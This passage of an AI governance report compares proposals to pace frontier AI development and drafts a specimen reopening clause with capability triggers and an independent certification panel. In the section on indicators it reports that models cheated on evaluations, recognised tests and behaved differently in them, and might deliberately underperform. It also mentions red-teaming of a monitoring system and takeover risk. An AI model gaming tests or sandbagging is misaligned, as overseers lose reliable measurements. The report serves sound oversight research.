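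Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed but not weaken, which would make it a one-way clause. Diario TI contrasts this with a draft bill from Anthropic, reported in October, that would have overridden state laws.

Anthropic has adopted a smaller version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for capabilities research, though safety work may continue. It also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller-scale research continued during the delay.

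Diario TI reports that Amodei presented these measures as experiments, so they are not commitments as this report defines the term. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can see the new one, and that the company alone decides when it is satisfied. The blog accepts that the schedule probably changed, because the company had already told investors in October of a delay of more than a month, and false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

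#### OpenAI's common limits

Pachocki wanted developers to commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it should apply, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

On 30 November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each threshold, and OpenAI said the test for the first should be whether people can still monitor the model. It also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models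 in September to work on safety and security.

Of the company proposals, OpenAI's comes closest to a clause that reopens a commitment when understanding improves, because better knowledge of how to monitor models would lift the limit. But OpenAI did not say who would decide whether the standards had been met. It accepted that interpreting them will need "some degree of judgment", and if the developers make that judgement themselves, each will have a strong interest in finding its own safeguards sufficient.

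#### The AI Futures Project's compute cap

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposes a cap that would apply without a trigger. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Companies would then use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make models more capable. In the paper's example disclosure, a company starts at 64 per cent. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

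*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every other restriction, including waiting periods, needs these disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* had listed more options in August. One would bar companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Another would set minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, and adjust them as the government measured how fast capabilities were growing. To discourage companies from passing off capabilities research as safety work, this option would by default require them to publish everything they produced with the safety share, so that competitors would also get any capabilities results.

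The most flexible option was a ceiling on risk, for example 1 per cent a month, with outside assessors estimating the danger from each company. Even at that ceiling, three companies that each ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months would together have a 42 per cent chance of disaster (1 − 0.99⁵⁴).

### What evidence would lift each restriction

Two proposals go beyond pacing. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, published a draft international agreement to prevent its premature creation. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and track AI chips to enforce the ban.

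On its own, that limit would become less restrictive over time, as any fixed limit would. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would fit under 10^24 in about four years. The draft therefore also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer, which would slow those efficiency gains. This is more robust than revising the limit every year but far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to find out what researchers are working on as well as how many chips they use.

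The restrictions are supposed to last until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risk, but this is a statement of purpose that parties could not use as a test. If one government thought the alignment problem was solved and another did not, the restrictions would continue by default, as the whaling moratorium has. Supporters would rather keep the restrictions too long than lift them too early, and they have a point if a mistake could mean extinction. But a government may not sign if it expects the restrictions never to be lifted.

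In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. As the magazine Reason described it in November, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress can repeal any ban it passes, but it would not have to vote when new evidence appears. Drafters could change that by requiring the new department to report by a set date on whether people can control the banned systems, and Congress to vote on the report.

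| Proposal | Trigger | Judge | Response | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable model | Not settled | No use for capabilities research | 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends it |
| Amodei's thresholds | A capability level set by an agency | The agency | Block training or use | Safety improves to match |
| Anthropic's 14-day bar | A model that advances the frontier | Anthropic | No use for capabilities research | 14 days |
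| Anthropic's training delay | None | Anthropic | Pretraining starts later | Anthropic is satisfied |
| OpenAI's common limits | An agreed level of perplexity and other measures | Not settled | No progress past the limit | Sufficient safeguards, starting with monitoring |
| AI Futures Project's cap | None; starts in January 2027 | Outside auditors for the figures | 15 per cent of compute for capabilities | A more durable regime |
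| Draft international agreement | Training above 10^24 operations | Coalition bodies | Ban | Development no longer poses catastrophic risk |

### Objections and replies

Competition law stands in the way of any private deal, because rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, whatever their motives. Alaga and Schuett had already identified this as a major obstacle, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A company acting alone can still delay its models, publish its measurements or adopt a limit that others happen to share. But Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to go first, since every week of delay lets rivals win customers, investors and staff.

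A statute would solve both problems, if one could pass. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that US legislation has largely stalled, although the Democrats will control both chambers from January. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 Democratic representatives. President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Supporters would therefore need at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives, which Wiblin thinks would be hard at today's level of concern.

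Foreign competition is another obstacle to slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered the September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese reaction was that it followed a "Cold War playbook". The best reply is ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American developers slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy and slow down too.

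This supports a slowdown of some months much better than one of several years, because Chinese developers would eventually catch up and then have to make progress on their own. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) believes that getting the risk very low would take many years and concludes that an international deal is probably necessary.

Other critics worry more about the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI and nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects large companies to write the rules in their own favour. His first complaint is overstated, because Amodei's June proposal allowed models to be blocked only for four named risks and called for safeguards against political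 favouritism, and Amodei's November essay asks for a defined administrative process. Lifland supports the power to block models but doubts that any process can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is immature.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges a trade-off between capping compute and capping assessed risk. A compute cap applies to every company equally, so an official can't easily use it to punish one of them. A ceiling on assessed risk adapts much better to new evidence, but it gives a malicious or incompetent government far more discretion.

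The last complaint is that the waiting period would delay AI too little to matter. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Lifland's estimates are similar, though for somewhat different milestones. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both analyses rely on the same model, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent models would be.

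The effect is small because researchers go on using the previous model while a new one is delayed. If the new model would make them 20 per cent faster, then in a 60-day delay they still do the work that would have taken 50 days with it, so they lose only 10 days. A dozen such delays in a row would set them back about 120 days. Postponing one training run has an even smaller effect, which Lifland's modelling puts at two to three days for Anthropic's six-week delay, though he thinks that is slightly too low.

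Amodei can reply that the agency could lengthen the wait, and that six weeks is "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both points are fair, but the second is about how far the delay would set Anthropic back, not how much time it would give everyone else. Four months is also well short of the year or two he hoped for in September. The AI Futures Project's compute cap would come closer to that, but Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they would use the time to negotiate something more durable.

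## Drafting a reopening clause for an AI safety framework

Even if Congress passes a waiting period, developers will probably write much of the detail on tests and safeguards themselves. They could add a reopening clause to their frameworks and copy its design from environmental agreements. But the environmental clauses that worked had several advantages that AI mostly lacks.

| Condition | Where it held | For AI in December 2026 |
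|---|---|---|
| An indicator the parties accept | The level of Lake Mead | Partly: tests rank models but give unreliable levels |
| An independent monitor | The Montreal Protocol's panels | Partly: reviewers need the developer's permission |
| A slow system | Sea level in the Thames Estuary | No: some capabilities double within months |
| Known parties | The Colorado River states | Partly: anyone can run a downloaded model |
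| Reversible error | Duck seasons, reset every year | Only while the developer controls the model |

### The indicator and the monitor

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI capability, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50 per cent. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated.

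Models also recognise when they are being tested. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study in which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar real work. The models mentioned being tested in 57 to 84 per cent of test cases, against 5 to 24 per cent in real use. They behaved worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Many had misread the test's purpose. Models succeeded in 61 per cent of attempts when they guessed the purpose correctly, and in 23 per cent when they guessed the opposite purpose. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

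According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better on this test still tended to behave better in real use. The scores can therefore be used to compare two models, but a threshold depends on the level of the score, which was wrong by a different amount for each model. Scores can also be wrong in the other direction. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports Anthropic's warning that a model could deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, either on instruction or by its own choice.

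METR is the obvious candidate for monitor, but it had only about 30 people when The Indian Express profiled it in *How do you measure an AI boom?* It has since raised commitments of about $71 million, according to its *Updates*, so money may not be the main constraint. Access is a harder problem. When METR evaluated Sol, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about Sol's risks that relied on non-public information. METR changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

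### Speed, parties and mistakes

The tuna commission reviews its catch rule every six years. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, which would mean about 15 doublings between reviews. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months, and two newer models have since exceeded both trends.

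The leading developers are easy to name. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 companies in China pledged in December 2024 to test models before release. But open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed models at the time of the 2025 report. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from such a model, but other people can restore it by retraining the model on fewer than 100 examples.

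Whether a mistake is reversible depends on how the developer releases the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded or stolen. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) classifies AI accidents by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it starts. Persistence is useful to drafters because a clause can allow some trial and error only where somebody can still stop the harm.

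### How early the trigger must come

As with the flood wall, the trigger has to allow for growth during the L months that the parties need to detect a crossing, review it and put safeguards in place. A capability that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time. If H is the level they are worried about, the trigger can be no higher than

T = H / 2^(L/D).

With D = 4 and L = 8, the capability doubles twice before the safeguards are ready, so the trigger must be a quarter of H. If the parties are worried about a time horizon of 64 hours, they have to act when it reaches 16 hours.

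The actual value of L is hard to estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that one evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR published its review of Anthropic's 11 February 2026 sabotage report 29 days after the report (METR, 2026). It began a broader study of Anthropic's research on 12 August (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026) and published the results 85 days later. If testing takes 14 days and we assume the developer needs another 90 to install safeguards, L is 133 days with the faster review and 189 with the slower one.

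AISI calculated from METR's data that D, the time the horizon takes to double, had been about 122 days at 80 per cent reliability. METR (2026) estimated 89 days at 50 per cent reliability for models released since 2024. The table shows the factor by which the trigger must be lower than H.

| Doubling time | L = 133 days | L = 189 days |
|---|---|---|
| 143 days (AISI's cyber tasks) | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 122 days (software, 80 per cent reliability) | 2.1 | 2.9 |
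| 89 days (software, 50 per cent reliability) | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 47 days (if progress were 1.9 times as fast) | 7.1 | 16 |

The 47-day doubling time in the last row comes from applying METR's November estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic to the 89-day figure. Nobody has measured it, and the row is included to show how sensitive the answer is to the doubling time, D. Halving D squares the factor, so a modest error in D can change the result more than settling a long argument over H would.

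Capability also rises in jumps, because developers produce new models one at a time. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, which was released two months earlier (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A model just below the trigger can therefore have a successor well above it. Drafters should add the usual gap between models to L, or require tests during training.

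### What a single number leaves out

The formula treats capability as one quantity, and time horizon is a poor single measure of it. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. When it changed its set of tasks in January 2026, the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

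Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do in practice. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which models' time horizons are shorter and grow more slowly on real work, which is messier than test tasks. If he is right, a trigger based on METR's trend would come too early for dangers that depend on messy work. It could still come too late for dangers such as hacking, where many tasks have a clear goal and a program can check success. A framework therefore needs a separate H, D and L for each danger. Even with separate values, a model with a quarter of the time horizon does not necessarily pose a quarter of the danger.

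### A specimen clause

The following draft is an illustration, and its numbers come from the example with D = 4 and L = 8. It assumes the other party is a regulator, because a developer cannot bind itself with a document it can rewrite alone.

| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| What is locked | For three years, the developer will test every new frontier model, give the certifier the full results and apply the listed safeguards to any model that meets a trigger. |
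| What may be reopened | The tests, the trigger levels and the list of safeguards. The duty to test, the certifier's access and this clause stay closed. |
| Trigger on conditions | A model reaches a 16-hour time horizon at 50 per cent reliability. If accepted scoring methods disagree, the highest result counts until the certifier rules. |
| Trigger on understanding | Evidence contradicts the attached, dated list of assumptions; behaviour in real use falls outside the range that tests predicted; or the tests can no longer measure the trigger level. |
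| Who certifies | The developer and the regulator each name one expert, and those two choose a third. If they cannot agree within 14 days, a named institution chooses. The panel rules within 30 days and publishes its conclusion, which the developer cannot edit. |
| Notice period | The developer publishes any approved loosening 60 days before it takes effect. Tightening can take effect at once. |
| Interim safeguards | From the day a trigger is met, the developer adds the listed security and monitoring, keeps the weights private and does not use the model to build more capable ones. |
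| One-way clause and exception | The developer can tighten any term alone. It can loosen one only if the panel finds that new evidence justifies it, and that the evidence does not rest only on tests the model could have manipulated. |
| Default outcome | The stricter terms stay in force. If the parties have not agreed after 90 days, the panel chooses between their final offers. |
| A rival's conduct | If the panel finds that a rival is using a comparable model without equivalent safeguards, it can lift the bar on using the model to build others. Security, monitoring and testing stay. |

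Several parts of the clause have precedents. In 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a framework with "yellow lines" that give early warning before the "red lines" that mark unacceptable risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. In the specimen, the yellow line is 16 hours and the red line is 64. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to define at least one tier of capability that no current model has reached and to estimate when they will reach it, which would give the panel a forecast to check. The trigger on understanding adapts the tuna commission's provision for exceptional circumstances, and the dated list of assumptions is meant to prevent arguments like Exxon's about what the trustees should have anticipated.

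Proposals for outside certification mostly concern the models or the safety plans. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks it should be illegal for a company to proceed with AI that could endanger everyone unless a neutral third party certifies that it meets clear safety standards. In 2025 METR advised the US government to prepare to require outside oversight of safety plans above some threshold of scale. The AEF-1 standard, mentioned in METR (2025), covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations and could set minimum terms for the panel.

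The nearest precedent for certifying the changes themselves comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of an AI medical device submit a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes and how the maker will test them. Once the FDA approves the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates the FDA's accountability as strong, but most of the roughly 1,250 AI devices the agency has authorised are narrow systems that reviewers can still assess, and none uses generative AI.

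### Three tests of the draft

#### An ambiguous result

GPT-5.6 Sol would have met the trigger immediately, because the highest of its three results was more than 270 hours. The panel would then have had 30 days to decide whether the true figure was above 16 hours. The panel might well have failed to decide, since even the strictest scoring gave a range of 5 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, would have posed the same problem if its scoring had been in dispute.

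The rule gives developers a good reason to pay for clearer tests, because uncertain results count against them. But it would also hold back many models that are probably harmless. A better draft would start the security and monitoring measures after any reading above 16 hours, but bar developers from using the model to build other models only if a second kind of evidence, such as the model's record in internal use, supported that reading.

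#### A threshold set too low

Suppose trials with human volunteers show that the danger begins at 128 hours, not 64. The trigger should then rise from 16 to 32 hours. The panel takes 30 days and the notice period another 60. With a doubling time of 89 days, a developer whose best model was at 16 hours when it applied will have one at about 32 hours when the change takes effect, so the higher trigger will give it almost no relief.

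A plan like the FDA's would help. The parties could agree in advance which trial results would raise the trigger and by how much. The panel would then only have to confirm the results, and the parties could drop the notice period for these changes. Measurement is the other obstacle, because METR considers its results above 16 hours unreliable. The panel should refuse to raise a trigger to a level that nobody can measure, even if the old level was clearly too low.

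#### A rival that ignores the safeguard

Carlsmith's example of two countries shows why a rival's conduct should matter. The chance of human extinction is 50 per cent if the first country builds superintelligence, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. Rushing therefore lowers the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival is rushing anyway, but raises it by 40 if the rival would have held back. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to cooperate as long as it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side would gain by defecting whatever the other did.

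The draft follows this logic by keeping the bar in place until the panel finds that a rival has gone ahead. Lifting it then makes sense because further delay would gain little time, whereas good security still prevents theft of the developer's own model. It is hard to prove that a rival has gone ahead, however, because the panel has no right to inspect a rival's unreleased models. It might learn of them only after months of use, and the careful developer would fall behind in the meantime. A law giving the panel access to every leading developer would largely solve this within one country, but not abroad.

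### Can firm terms survive such fast change?

Critics can use the timing formula to argue against the whole idea. A three-year lock would cover about 12 doublings at 89 days each. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and by May was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable, so a clause based on those tests would have needed revising within four months. Estimates of the pace of change also shift quickly. Mowshowitz notes that the published figure for Anthropic's acceleration rose from at least 1.5 to about 1.9 in roughly six weeks, which is shorter than the specimen clause's notice period.

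If the lead factor reached 16, a concern set at 64 hours would need a trigger at 4 hours, which leading models had already passed by the end of 2025. If every new model meets the trigger, it becomes a permanent rule. Rost's deeper objection is that disclosure works for a simple sentencing tool but loses much of its value when a system can game its own evaluation. In that case, a panel with full access could still be wrong.

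This is a convincing case against fixing numbers in advance, but a weaker one against fixing a procedure. The panel's access, its deadlines and the default outcome do not become obsolete when a model improves. The panel can also examine the safeguards directly, so it does not have to rely entirely on how a model behaves in tests. In 2026, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. If the trigger has to be so low that every frontier model meets it, the drafters should require the safeguards for all frontier models and use the clause only to decide when to relax that requirement.

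### Why discretion alone is not a commitment

Alternatively, a developer can promise to use good judgement and publish its reasons, which sometimes works. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra met its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for AI self-improvement, and OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. A company that wanted to hide that its model had crossed a threshold could have interpreted the test results more favourably.

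But outsiders cannot tell from this what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had been late or much more expensive. A promise to use judgement is almost impossible to break, because the developer can describe any decision as its best judgement. It therefore gives regulators nothing to enforce. It also gives careful rivals little reason to hold back, because in a stag hunt each side's restraint depends on what it expects from the other. When Anthropic made its revisions, for example, outsiders could not tell whether the reason was new evidence or convenience.

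California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them change those frameworks. The three-year lock in the specimen would therefore have to be written into a contract, licence or statute that the developer cannot amend alone.
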